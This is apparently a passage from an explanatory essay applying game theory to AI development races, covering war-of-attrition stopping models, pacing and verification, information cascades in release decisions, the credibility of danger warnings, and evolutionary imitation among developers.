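When news travels faster than this, every equilibrium in the example ends with both developers stopping, but each would rather stop second. This is a war of attrition, a contest in which each side wants the fight to end but hopes the other will give in first. The developer that stops second keeps the lead it built up before it heard the news. When detection is fast, this lead is worth about 7.5 times the average delay in years. But each year in which both hold out lowers each one's payoff by about 7.5,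 so if they hold out for as long as the average news delay, they lose as much as the lead is worth. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under fairly general conditions, fast monitoring keeps the expected overshoot beyond the upper bound to the same order as the detection delay.

### Trust in a rival's rationality

The proof fails more seriously when a developer doubts that its rival would respond at all. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each developer is rational with probability *p* and otherwise a "crazy type" that never stops. David Kreps and Robert Wilson used the same approach in 1982 to study how firms build reputations.

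Suppose news of a stop takes two years on average to reach the other developer. Stopping first against a rational rival is then worth 3.24. If a rational rival has already stopped, continuing until the news arrives and then stopping is worth 5.45.

Developers can coordinate by stopping together on a date that both expect. On that date, each is tempted to keep going until it can confirm that the other really stopped. If the rival is rational, yielding to this temptation costs 10 − 5.45 = 4.55. If the rival is crazy, it saves 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44, the loss from stopping alone. Stopping on the date is therefore worthwhile when

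4.55*p* ≥ 0.44(1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be at least about 8.7%.

One developer can also stop first and hope that the other follows. This is better than racing forever when

2.07*p* ≥ 0.44(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is at least about 17.4%. The 2.07 is the difference between 3.24 and 1.18.

These two cutoffs divide trust into three regions:

- **Below 8.7%,** no rational developer ever stops, and disaster is certain.
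- **Between 8.7% and 17.4%,** rational developers may stop together immediately or race forever, and both outcomes are equilibria.
- **Above 17.4%,** endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. The chance that two rational developers nevertheless race forever is at most the square of the ratio between the cutoff odds (0.21) and the actual odds, *p*/(1 − *p*).

The guarantee in the third region is weak when *p* is low. It limits the chance of endless racing to at most 71% when *p* is 20%, and to at most about 4% when *p* is 50%.

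The cutoffs in this example are low because racing is almost worthless. Developers who think the technology is less dangerous need much more confidence in each other before they stop. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2, *α* is 0.15, *β* is 0.1 and news takes five years on average, with the discount rate still at 0.1. Racing forever is then worth 4, stopping alone 2.5 and stopping together 10, and the same formulas give cutoffs of 51% and 60%.

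### Rational racing against a supposedly irrational rival

Both developers may be rational and still race to disaster because each thinks the other probably isn't. Each chooses its best response to that belief, without following a crowd or miscalculating its payoffs, so distrust alone can lead to the same result as herd behaviour.

In the endless race, rational and crazy developers behave identically, so a developer can't correct its belief about a rival by watching it race. Developer A would be wrong to treat developer B's latest release as proof of recklessness, because a rational B with the same fears would have released too.

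A cares only whether B would stop, and B might continue without being irrational in any ordinary sense. B might follow a rule of always matching the leader, or it might calculate perfectly but think the hazard is too low to justify stopping. Disagreement about the danger can therefore have the same effect as distrust of the rival's reasoning.

### Why faster news can destroy an early stop

Faster detection helps a developer that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it undermines a joint stop on an agreed date, because each developer loses less by waiting to confirm that the other has stopped.

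In the first example, let *p* be about 8.3%, which corresponds to odds of 0.09. As the average delay shrinks, the outcome changes twice:

| Average delay | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Rational developers stop together at once, or race forever |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 years | Rational developers always race forever |
| Less than 0.56 years | Endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, and one developer can stop first with the other following |

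With a detection delay of three years, a developer that waits to confirm its rival has stopped runs a large risk of disaster in the meantime, so it may as well stop on the agreed date. At one year, the risk is low enough to make waiting tempting, which rules out a joint stop, but the rival would still respond too slowly to make stopping first worthwhile. Below about seven months, stopping becomes possible again, but only if one developer goes first. Even instant detection only guarantees that the chance of two rational developers racing forever is at most 30%.

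In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded from the July draft that a slowdown would need companies to share information about their development, along with tools to verify it. He compared this to nuclear arms control. The comparison is reasonable, but a modest improvement in monitoring could make matters worse if developers barely trust each other, though it would not if trust were high.

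### Developers that can pause and resume

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each developer choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced developer is at or below the threshold. Beyond that point, the hazard rate is positive and may grow with the distance. Pausing above the threshold doesn't end the danger until the threshold catches up.

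The paper compares two profiles, which are complete plans for both developers. In the racing profile, both always move at full speed. In the pacing profile, developers that are level with each other move at speed *g* once they reach the threshold. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one developer is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses the best time to wait for it.

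Which outcome would the developers prefer? Suppose they start level at the safety threshold. Under pacing, their profits grow at a rate of *g*(*α* − *β*) without any risk, so each payoff is

1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

Under racing, profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but the developers face danger. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that danger as an effective hazard *h*, the constant hazard rate that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, possibly changing, hazard. The payoff is then

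1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *h*).

Pacing pays at least as much as racing when *h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If *g* = 0.5 and *α* − *β* = 0.2, pacing lowers each developer's annual profit growth by 0.10, so both prefer to slow down only if the effective hazard of racing is more than 0.10.

Whether they actually slow down depends on two equilibrium cutoffs. Below the first, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), lasting joint pacing is not an equilibrium. This cutoff equals the dividing line above because a developer that races from a tie can't fall behind. It can secure at least the joint racing payoff whatever its rival does, so it won't accept less from pacing.

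Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds the upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*. A developer that slows down against a rival that always races gives up growth and gets no restraint in return. If *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.3, the upper cutoff is 0.25 and the lower one is 0.10. Racing and pacing are both equilibria in the middle range of hazard between those values.

Between the cutoffs, both developers would be better off pacing but may be stuck racing. This range is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it grows with the profit that developers take from each other. In one of the paper's examples, a leader with a small head start faces a rival that will race regardless. The leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races immediately and only slightly less, 0.3396, if it paces until the rival catches up and then races.

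Copying can help sustain restraint. Under a grim trigger strategy, for example, both developers pace until either departs from the plan, and then both race forever. Each holds back because it expects the other to match any acceleration. A developer that says it will speed up if its rival does might therefore be deterring a race. The threat works only if the rival believes it and the developer can see that the rival is keeping to the plan. A false alarm would start the race that the threat was meant to prevent.

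Starting late makes pacing harder. With the same discount rate of 0.3 and constant hazard of 0.15 above the threshold, two developers who are level with each other will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes less than about a year. If it would take longer, they race even under the pacing profile.

Cooperation between developers can also be unsafe. Under certain conditions, which these figures meet, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which developers take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. A profit-maximising agreement could therefore leave the public exposed to disaster. But developers in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

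### How long can a developer hide its progress?

AI developers use new systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to the second model by assuming that a capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag *L*. A developer that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival can react. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap.

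Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag. In the middle range, it is possible only if the lag is short enough. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. For a constant hazard above the threshold and the figures already used, the formula for the longest workable lag gives:

| Hazard rate | Longest lag that permits pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.7 years |
| 0.15 | 1.8 years |
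| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | any |

These figures describe an invented industry, but they illustrate how a few months of secrecy can be enough to break an agreement when developers only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside AI evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, inside companies so that rivals learn about progress before release.

In the second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, more visibility never makes pacing harder. It can do harm in *Racing to Ruin* because it shows developers when a rival has stopped permanently, and each is tempted to wait for that. In the second model, it shows them when a rival has broken the plan. Learning this sooner shortens the time in which a developer can gain from cheating and doesn't reward anyone for waiting.

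### What verification would have to achieve

Verification would therefore have to detect secret acceleration while the other side can still respond. Checking released models would be too late if a company builds the important lead internally. Inspectors would need to examine training runs, the computing power devoted to research, and the abilities of unreleased models.

Developers would also need evidence of what a rival would do if others stopped. Records of computer use can't provide this while everyone is racing, because rational developers then behave the same way as crazy ones, which are determined never to stop. A developer could provide more useful evidence by taking a step that a crazy one would refuse, such as giving an outside body the power to halt its training runs. Sharing estimates of the danger could also help if developers mainly fear that a rival sees no reason to stop.

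Another approach is to reduce the loss from stopping alone, which was 0.44 in the first example. Both trust cutoffs, measured as odds, are proportional to that loss. Halving it, perhaps by compensating a developer whose rival carries on, would lower both cutoffs by at least half, even if detection were no faster.

Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a potentially self-enforcing exchange between a leader and a laggard. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The laggard can still threaten to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement, so the bargain can work where a promise of payment would not be credible. When the rewards of dominance are high, however, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

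The time available to respond to a violation may also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause development while their computing power continues to grow. The longer the pause lasts, the more computing power the follower has, and the sooner it could reach the leader's frozen position if it broke the agreement. In an illustrative scenario where computing power doubles every six months, catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause but less than 6 months after two years.

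As the response time falls, deterring a secret advance requires more monitoring. The agreement can last only while monitoring costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. In Gan's main example, this holds until month 18.9. If both countries also carry out verified safety research, it holds until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. Doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium throughout, so affordable monitoring makes a pause possible but doesn't ensure that the countries will choose it.

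The dates depend on assumed costs and payoffs, and the costs include only the resources spent on monitoring. Gan notes that they leave out another obstacle, which is that the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this obstacle to explain why arms control is rare. The problem is greatest between close rivals. In Gan's scenario, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

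## What can a developer learn from a rival's decision to release?

A developer may copy a rival's release even if it has lost no customers to that rival, because it sees the release as a sign that the rival's tests found nothing alarming. It may also infer that the rival expects customers to pay and regulators to accept the risk.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed how such learning can lead rational people into the same mistake. In Banerjee's example, 100 diners choose one after another between two restaurants. Everyone knows there is a 51% chance that the left-hand one is better, and each diner also has a private tip. All the tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour the right-hand restaurant, but the diner with the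 one tip for the left goes first and chooses the left.

The second diner works out what the first one's tip was. It cancels out her own, so she goes by the 51% odds and also chooses the left-hand restaurant. She would have done so whatever her tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice, faces the same problem and makes the same decision. All 100 diners choose the left-hand restaurant, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that the right-hand one is better. If the second diner had followed her own tip, the third and everyone after would have chosen the right-hand restaurant.

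### How a cascade starts

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2024, describes a simple model of this process. Applied to AI, the model would assume that a new kind of system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe to release. Developers decide in a fixed order, and each first runs a private test that gives the right answer with probability *p* > 1/2. They see earlier developers' decisions but not their test results. Releasing an unsafe system and holding back a safe one are equally bad mistakes, and a developer whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own test.

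1. The first developer follows its test, so its decision reveals the result.
2. If the second developer's test disagrees with the first one's, the two results cancel out and it follows its own. If they agree, it does the same as the first. Either way, its decision also reveals its result.
3. If both released, the third developer knows of two good results. Even if its own test is bad, the good results outnumber the bad by two to one, so it releases.
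4. The third developer would have released whatever its test showed, so the fourth learns nothing from its decision. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after it.

This is an information cascade. Two early decisions to hold back would start a cascade of caution in the same way. If the first two developers disagree, their results cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

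A pair of tests is right twice with probability *p*² and wrong twice with probability (1 − *p*)². Because a pair that disagrees only restarts the process, the chance that the cascade is wrong is

(1 − *p*)² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

| Accuracy of each test | Chance of error, one test alone | Chance of a wrong cascade | Chance of error, majority of 25 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 31% | 15% |
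| 0.7 | 30% | 16% | 2% |

Copying is rational here because a developer in a cascade makes fewer mistakes than it would alone. But its accuracy stops improving once the cascade starts, no matter how many other developers have their own tests. The chance of a wrong cascade is even higher in the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues, where people with evenly balanced evidence toss a coin. It is 37% when tests are right 60% of the time and 25% when they are right 70% of the time.

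Cascades start early because earlier decisions only have to outweigh one private test. If each test is right 70% of the time, a cascade has started after two developers in 58% of cases and after four in 82%. On average, fewer than four developers act on their own evidence before a cascade starts.

Small changes to the model can leave a cascade based on even less evidence. If the first developer's tests are 71% accurate and everyone else's are 70% accurate, the second developer copies the first whatever its own test shows. The whole industry then relies on a single test, and the chance of error rises from 16% to 29%. If testing costs anything, the second developer doesn't test, because no result would give it a strong enough reason to depart from the first one's decision. Developers that can choose when to act may all wait for the best-informed one and then immediately follow it, as in a 1997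 model by Zhang that the survey describes. Several releases in quick succession could therefore be based on only one company's evidence.

### Why weak news can end a long cascade

If each test has an accuracy of 0.7, a system with two good results is 84% likely to be safe. A developer in the cascade that gets a bad result still puts the chance at 70%, so it releases. Suppose someone then publishes a report, no more accurate than one developer's test, that the system is unsafe. The report lowers the shared estimate from 84% to 70%. A developer with a bad result of its own now puts the chance at 50% and follows its own test again. This holds whether 3 or 300 developers have already released, because everyone knows that the later releases added no evidence.

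Repeated public news makes people considerably more likely to settle on the right choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the chance that a sequence of people has done so by the time the thousandth decides, when each private signal is 75% accurate. The chance is 81% with no public information, 86% if an average of one equally accurate public signal arrives over the whole sequence, and 98% if the average is ten.

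Copying driven by payoffs is much harder to stop. Tan predicts that even a limited AI disaster would not slow a race unless it changed the payoffs, for example by prompting new liability rules. So if modest but credible bad news makes developers test for longer, they were probably copying each other for information. If they carry on regardless, competition is a better explanation, or they have overestimated how much evidence the earlier releases contained.

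### When several people copy the same source

A rational person in a cascade copies others but knows that their agreement is weak evidence. Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, argue that this severely limits rational imitation in general. Their argument uses four people. The first acts without seeing anyone else's choice, the second and third each see the first's choice but not each other's, and the fourth sees all three.

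Suppose that each person's action reveals how confident they are that some claim is true, and that everyone began at 50%. The first person is 5/6 confident, and the second and third, who each saw only the first person's action, are 2/3 confident. A fourth person sees all three actions and has no evidence of her own. She should conclude that the claim is probably false, even though the other three all think it is probably true. The second and third would have been 5/6 confident without evidence of their own, so each must have found evidence against the claim, and together that evidence outweighs the first person's evidence for it.

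Odds make the calculation simple. The first person's odds are 5 to 1, and the other two have odds of 2 to 1, which already include the first person's evidence. Multiplying the second and third persons' odds counts that evidence twice, so the fourth must divide by it once:

2 × 2 ÷ 5 = 4/5, or a probability of 4/9.

If she treated the three opinions as independent, she would multiply all three odds, get 20 to 1 and be 95% sure of the claim. With the other two opinions fixed, the fourth person should be less confident the more confident the first person is, which Eyster and Rabin call "anti-imitation". The published version, *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful* (2014), states more generally that among people linked by observing one another, a rational person imitates at most one on balance, after subtracting those she moves against.

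Eyster and Rabin's main example is from medicine. Doctors treated syphilis mainly with mercury from the 16th century to the early 20th, despite its horrible and sometimes lethal side effects. Eyster and Rabin concede that it is surprisingly hard, even now, to judge how well mercury worked, but they think it very unlikely that the benefits outweighed the harm. They explain how doctors could have been wrong for so long with a model in which doctors see what earlier doctors prescribed but not whether the patients recovered.

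In the model, a good medicine cures 20% of patients and a bad one cures 10%. A doctor who has had one success with a medicine should drop it after six failures. Later doctors try the medicine because the first one kept using it, and most see too few patients to learn much. In one version, an average of 63 doctors try a bad medicine before one rejects it, and 31 of them use it on at least two patients without switching. A rational doctor who knows that 32 colleagues have kept using the medicine should still drop it after six failures of her own, because only the first colleague's choice was evidence of a cure. When doctors see fewer patients, she should drop it after six failures even if 730 colleagues have kept using it.

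A doctor who took each of the 32 colleagues' choices as evidence of a separate cure would continue the treatment through 188 failures. This mistake is redundancy neglect, treating several people's actions as independent evidence when they drew on the same source. Under Eyster and Rabin's definition, if a person's most recent predecessors all raise their confidence by some amount, measured in log odds, she raises hers by more than that amount. They prove that even a mild form of the error can make a whole society certain of something false while new and sometimes very strong evidence keeps arriving, provided that nobody anti-imitates.

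The errors come from early evidence, which people count again at every step. In an earlier paper, *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) studied people who assume that everyone before them acted only on private evidence. The third person counts the first one's evidence twice, the fourth counts it four times and the tenth 256 times. In a simulation, the tenth person gave the truth a chance of 5% or less in 11% of cases. Among rational people with the same evidence, this happened in 0.2% of cases.

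Rational people can't often be both confident and wrong. Starting from even odds, they can be 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time. Information cascades can therefore explain frequent mistakes by developers who know that their evidence is thin. If developers were often certain that unsafe releases were safe, redundancy neglect would be a better explanation.

### Four releases, one evaluation

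Suppose an outside evaluator tests a new safeguard that the whole industry wants to use, and reports that it works. Such reports are right 70% of the time, and before this one, the safeguard was as likely to work as not. Companies A, B, C and D rely on the report and release models that depend on the safeguard without testing it themselves. Company E runs its own test, which is also 70% accurate, and the safeguard fails. If the two tests' errors are independent, the probability that the safeguard works is 50%, because the two results cancel out and the four releases add no evidence beyond the report.

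| How E interprets the four releases | Before its own test | After the failed test |
|---|---|---|
| One report that four companies relied on | 70% | 50% |
| Two independent tests, then two companies copying | 84% | 70% |
| Four independent tests | 97% | 93% |

The first row is correct, and E has good reason to hold back if an unsafe release would do serious harm. E could rationally reach the second row if it didn't know about the shared report and assumed that each company had run its own test. If E knows that all four used the same report and still reaches the third row, it is neglecting redundancy. A sixth company that made the same mistake after seeing E release would be almost 99% sure that the safeguard worked before running any test, even though nobody had produced new evidence for it.

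Now suppose that A, B, C and D do run their own independent tests. The evaluator announces that it is 90% confident in the safeguard. Each company's own results then lower its confidence, and each announces 80%. If all of them reason correctly, a fifth company with no evidence of its own should combine these announcements and put the chance that the safeguard works at only 26%. But a release is a yes-or-no decision. If the four companies released their models without publishing their confidence, the fifth company could not see the fall from 90% to 80%, and would probably find the four releases reassuring.

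### Do AI developers learn from one another like this?

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes AI research as having become much more secretive over several years, so developers see more of their rivals' decisions than of the evidence behind them. This fits one condition of the cascade model well. Developers also see releases more readily than decisions to hold back. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model in which people see only how many others have adopted something and don't know their own place in the queue. In that model, only a cascade of adoption can occur, and in a large population one almost always does, whether or not adopting is the right choice.

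Other conditions for a cascade fit less well, because developers build different models and know their own best. Suppose there is a 50% chance that E's model shares whatever makes its rivals' models safe or unsafe, and that otherwise their releases are no evidence about E's model. Two good test results at rivals would raise the chance of safety to 84% for an identical model, but only to 67% for E's. A bad test of its own then lowers it to 47%, so E should follow its test and no cascade starts. Rivals' releases are better evidence about what developers share, such as demand for a product, the reaction of regulators or the reliability of a common safeguard.

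Developers also see some of the consequences of a rival's release. An obvious accident could end a cascade at once, but the absence of one is weak evidence of safety when accidents are rare. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of causing a visible accident in its first three months, three months without one raise the estimated chance that the model is safe from 50% to only 53%. Even when people can see results, they may not find the best option. The survey gives an example in which everyone settles on an action that turns out fairly well and nobody tries a better one. Similarly, developers that release early never see what longer testing would have found.

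The standard cascade model leaves out payoff externalities, so it assumes that a developer with bad test results would want to hold back. In a race, it might release anyway. Suppose that competitive pressure makes developers release half of the models that fail a test with an accuracy of 0.7. One release then raises the estimated chance of safety from 50% to only 57%, compared with 70% without that pressure. It takes four releases in a row, rather than two, to outweigh a developer's own bad result. A rational developer should therefore learn less from a rival's release as competition gets stronger. Developers that readily copy releases under intense competition are probably responding to the competition itself or overestimating how much the releases reveal about safety.

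Cascades waste the most information in large populations, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. With five developers and tests that are right 70% of the time, the fifth to decide is wrong 18% of the time if it sees only the others' decisions, and 16% if it sees all their results. Hiding evidence harms decisions in such a small group mainly because real test results contain much more than a single yes or no.

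### Why rivals may ignore a warning

A developer that finds a danger could tell its rivals instead of waiting for them to interpret its decisions, but they may suspect that it wants to slow them down. Suppose the next generation of models has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Developer A's monitoring detects a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. If its rival B knows that A reports honestly, a warning raises B's estimate of the danger from 10% to 64%. If B thinks A would issue a warning in 40% of safe cases, mostly to gain time, the same warning raises B's estimate to only 18%.

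*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this problem with two competing labs. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. The first result is a "hysteresis trap" (hysteresis is a lag in a system's response to changed conditions). Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a threshold of risk for acting. The labs then fail to act jointly even when the warnings are compelling.

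The second result is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing only what makes a danger look severe, and that warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A leader that is far ahead may therefore have the most trouble convincing others of a danger, even though it may be the first to see it.

The public has a similar reason to doubt developers' warnings. When leading developers asked for a slowdown in September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) noted that they had spent years warning of extraordinary danger while their business grew enormously. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch wrote in 1992 that actions may be the most credible source of information. By that standard, a warning is more convincing from a company that also delays its own release, because delaying over an invented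 danger would be expensive.

### Publishing evidence as well as decisions

In the simple model, a large population that can see every test result eventually makes the right choice, while one that sees only decisions may never do so. For publication to have this effect among AI developers, they would have to publish failed tests as well as successful ones. Otherwise, rivals would have the same reason to distrust the published results as in the early-warning model. Developers would also have to state which evaluations they relied on. In the shared-safeguard example, E would know from this alone to count the four releases as a single report.

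Labs would still compete if they published safety evidence, whereas the immediate publication of capability findings removes the contest between them in Gan's model. A developer might still release after learning from the safety evidence that a safeguard was unreliable, if its rivals were taking its customers.

The timing and number of reports matter. A single early report can do harm if it is slightly more accurate than each developer's own test, because every developer then follows it and their private results never become visible. Several evaluators who work separately, and publish only when all have finished, would avoid this. Banerjee makes a similar point about his diners, who might agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. The survey gives an old example from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted in reverse order of seniority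 so that the junior ones could not simply defer to the most respected.

Verifying a warning matters more than publicizing it. Fudenberg and Koh propose placing outside evaluators inside companies to track progress, and these evaluators could also confirm that a reported danger is real. This would help most when the company giving the warning is too far ahead for its rivals to check the claim themselves.

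Publishing evidence also has a drawback, because a developer that can read its rivals' test results has less reason to pay for its own tests. Each developer would then know more about its rivals' models but less about the one it was about to release. Requiring every developer to test its own model before release would prevent this.

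## What happens if developers follow rules of thumb?

Developers in the race models work out their best responses. A developer's managers might instead just copy a rival that seems to be doing better. Evolutionary game theory describes how strategies spread through a group that behaves this way. Biologists developed the theory for animals, whose successful traits spread through reproduction, but it also applies to companies that imitate each other's successful strategies.

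A common way to model imitation is the Fermi rule. From time to time, developer A compares its payoff *f*(A) with the payoff *f*(B) of another developer, B, and adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*f*(B) − *f*(A)))).

The selection strength, β, measures how much differences in payoff matter. If β is 0, A copies other developers half the time, whatever their payoffs. If β is very large, A copies any developer that is doing better and none that is doing worse. In between, A makes mistakes. When β times the payoff gap is 1, A copies a more successful rival 73% of the time and a rival that is behind by the same amount 27% of the time.

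Developers who only copy each other can't adopt a strategy that nobody uses. Modellers therefore add mutation, a small chance that a developer picks a strategy at random, as a company might under a new chief executive.

### A race between safe and unsafe teams

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied this rule to a population of teams that race in pairs. A safe team needs *W* rounds of development to win a prize *B*. An unsafe team works *s* times as fast and avoids the cost of safety work, but with probability *pᵣ* it loses everything it has earned in a disaster. Both teams also earn profits during the race, and they share the prize if they finish together.

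Each team follows one of three strategies. Teams using Always Safe or Always Unsafe never change their behaviour. A team using Conditionally Safe starts safe, then copies its rival's move from the previous round.

When the prize is near, it dwarfs the interim profits and the cost of safety, so both can be ignored. The average payoffs per round, as multiples of *B*/*W*, are then:

- 1/2 for each of two safe teams
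- (1 − *pᵣ*)*s* for an unsafe team racing a safe one, which gets 0
- (1 − *pᵣ*)*s*/2 for each of two unsafe teams

Teams earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1/2 > (1 − *pᵣ*)*s*/2, or *pᵣ* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether safe conduct spreads is a separate matter. If mutations are rare, the teams nearly always agree, and the long-run outcome depends on which strategy can more easily take over from the other. In a large population, this is the risk-dominant strategy, the one that earns more when both are equally common. Safe conduct is risk dominant when

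1/2 + 0 > (1 − *pᵣ*)*s* + (1 − *pᵣ*)*s*/2, or *pᵣ* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

Between these two thresholds, imitation spreads unsafe conduct even though the teams would earn more if they all acted safely. For *s* = 1.5, this dilemma zone covers disaster probabilities from 33% to 78%.

### Would calculating teams do any better?

Against an unsafe rival, a rational team also chooses to be unsafe, because a safe team would get nothing. Against a safe rival, it chooses to be unsafe if (1 − *pᵣ*)*s* > 1/2, which means that *pᵣ* is below 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 67% here. The table shows the payoffs when *B*/*W* is 100:

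| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Rational play | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | either | unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | either | safe |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at 60% and a coordination game at 70%. Developers who calculate and developers who imitate behave the same way in three quarters of the dilemma zone, so unsafe conduct there doesn't reveal how developers make decisions.

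The two approaches differ between 67% and 78%. At 70%, a lone unsafe team earns 45 while the safe teams earn about 50, so imitators mostly ignore it. But if more than about 18% of the teams happen to turn unsafe, the unsafe ones earn more and the others copy them. A return to safety would require about 82% to turn safe by chance, so the population is unsafe most of the time in the long run. The first switch may take a very long time, though, and until then imitators behave just like rational teams that trust each other.

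These thresholds depend on averaging payoffs per round, which rewards a fast team as if it could start another race immediately. If each race's prize counts only once, speed drops out of the formulas. Safety is then collectively better at any level of risk, but imitation still spreads unsafe conduct as long as the chance of disaster is below 67%. The thresholds also leave out harm to the public, so when Han and colleagues describe unsafe development as collectively preferable at low risk, they mean preferable for the teams.

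They find the same thresholds for near prizes even if a disaster also destroys a safe rival's earnings, because a safe team that loses the race has almost no earnings left to destroy, unlike a real developer with a profitable business.

### Matching a rival in short and long races

The Conditionally Safe strategy is a simple form of the copying that developers describe. When the prize is near, the strategy achieves nothing, because the unsafe team gains a lead in the first round, keeps that lead after its rival starts matching its speed, and takes the whole prize.

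When the prize is distant, interim profits matter more, and matching a rival's behaviour can discourage unsafe conduct. With interim profits of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1, *s* = 1.5 and no outside monitoring, Always Safe is risk dominant over Always Unsafe only when the chance of disaster exceeds 64%. The threshold for Conditionally Safe is 25%. However, the paper's payoff table leaves out the disaster risk from a Conditionally Safe team after it turns unsafe. Including that risk raises the threshold to 50%, which is also where safety becomes collectively better.

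Monitoring has a large effect in long races. Suppose outsiders detect unsafe work half the time, and a team caught doing it earns nothing for that round. With the same figures, Always Safe is risk dominant at every level of risk. When the chance of disaster is below 33%, the teams would earn more if all were unsafe, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in that range, but this conclusion depends on leaving the public's losses out of the payoffs.

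### Larger races and unequal developers

If *N* teams race for a near prize, safe conduct is risk dominant only when the risk *pᵣ* is above 1 − 1/(*NH*ₙ*s*), where *H*ₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. The upper end of the dilemma zone therefore rises from 78% with two teams to 94% with five, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones. Rational teams do little better, since up to a risk of 87%, unsafe conduct is their best choice whatever the others do.

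Real companies also differ in size and influence. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the teams on networks where each races and imitates only its neighbours. Arranging them in a regular grid changed little. In short races, networks with a few highly connected hubs considerably reduced unsafe conduct but didn't eliminate it. Making some of the best-connected teams permanently safe reduced it further. In long races, one permanently safe hub among 1,000 teams was usually enough to make every team safe.

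The advantage of hubs nearly disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's payoff by its number of links. A hub takes part in more races and so earns more in total, and its neighbours copy its behaviour even if its success comes from its position. AI developers could make a similar mistake by copying a rival's early release when the rival succeeded because it had more chips or users.

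### Why copying the winner makes competition fiercer

In 1997, Fernando Vega-Redondo proved that firms that copy their most profitable competitor can compete harder than rational firms would. *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) uses an example with three firms that each choose how much to produce. Production is free, and the price is 120 minus total output. Combined profits are highest if each firm produces 20 units, but in equilibrium each produces 30 and earns 900.

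Suppose one of three firms raises its output from 30 to 35 units. The price falls from 30 to 25, so the firm's profit drops to 875, but the profits of the other two drop to 750. Because the first firm now earns the most, the others copy it, and each then earns 525. This can repeat until each firm produces 40 units and none makes a profit.

In this process, a firm's strategy spreads if the firm earns more than its rivals, even if its own profit falls. The same happens in the toy contest, where each developer divides its effort between speed *x* and safety 1 − *x*. Within a contest, each developer's expected payoff is proportional to its own *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 1/2. Developers that copy whoever has the highest expected payoff therefore end up at a speed of 1/2, however many there are. The prize is then lost half the time, compared with 33% of the time for two rational developers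 and 44% for five. With two developers, each expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.33 if both were rational.

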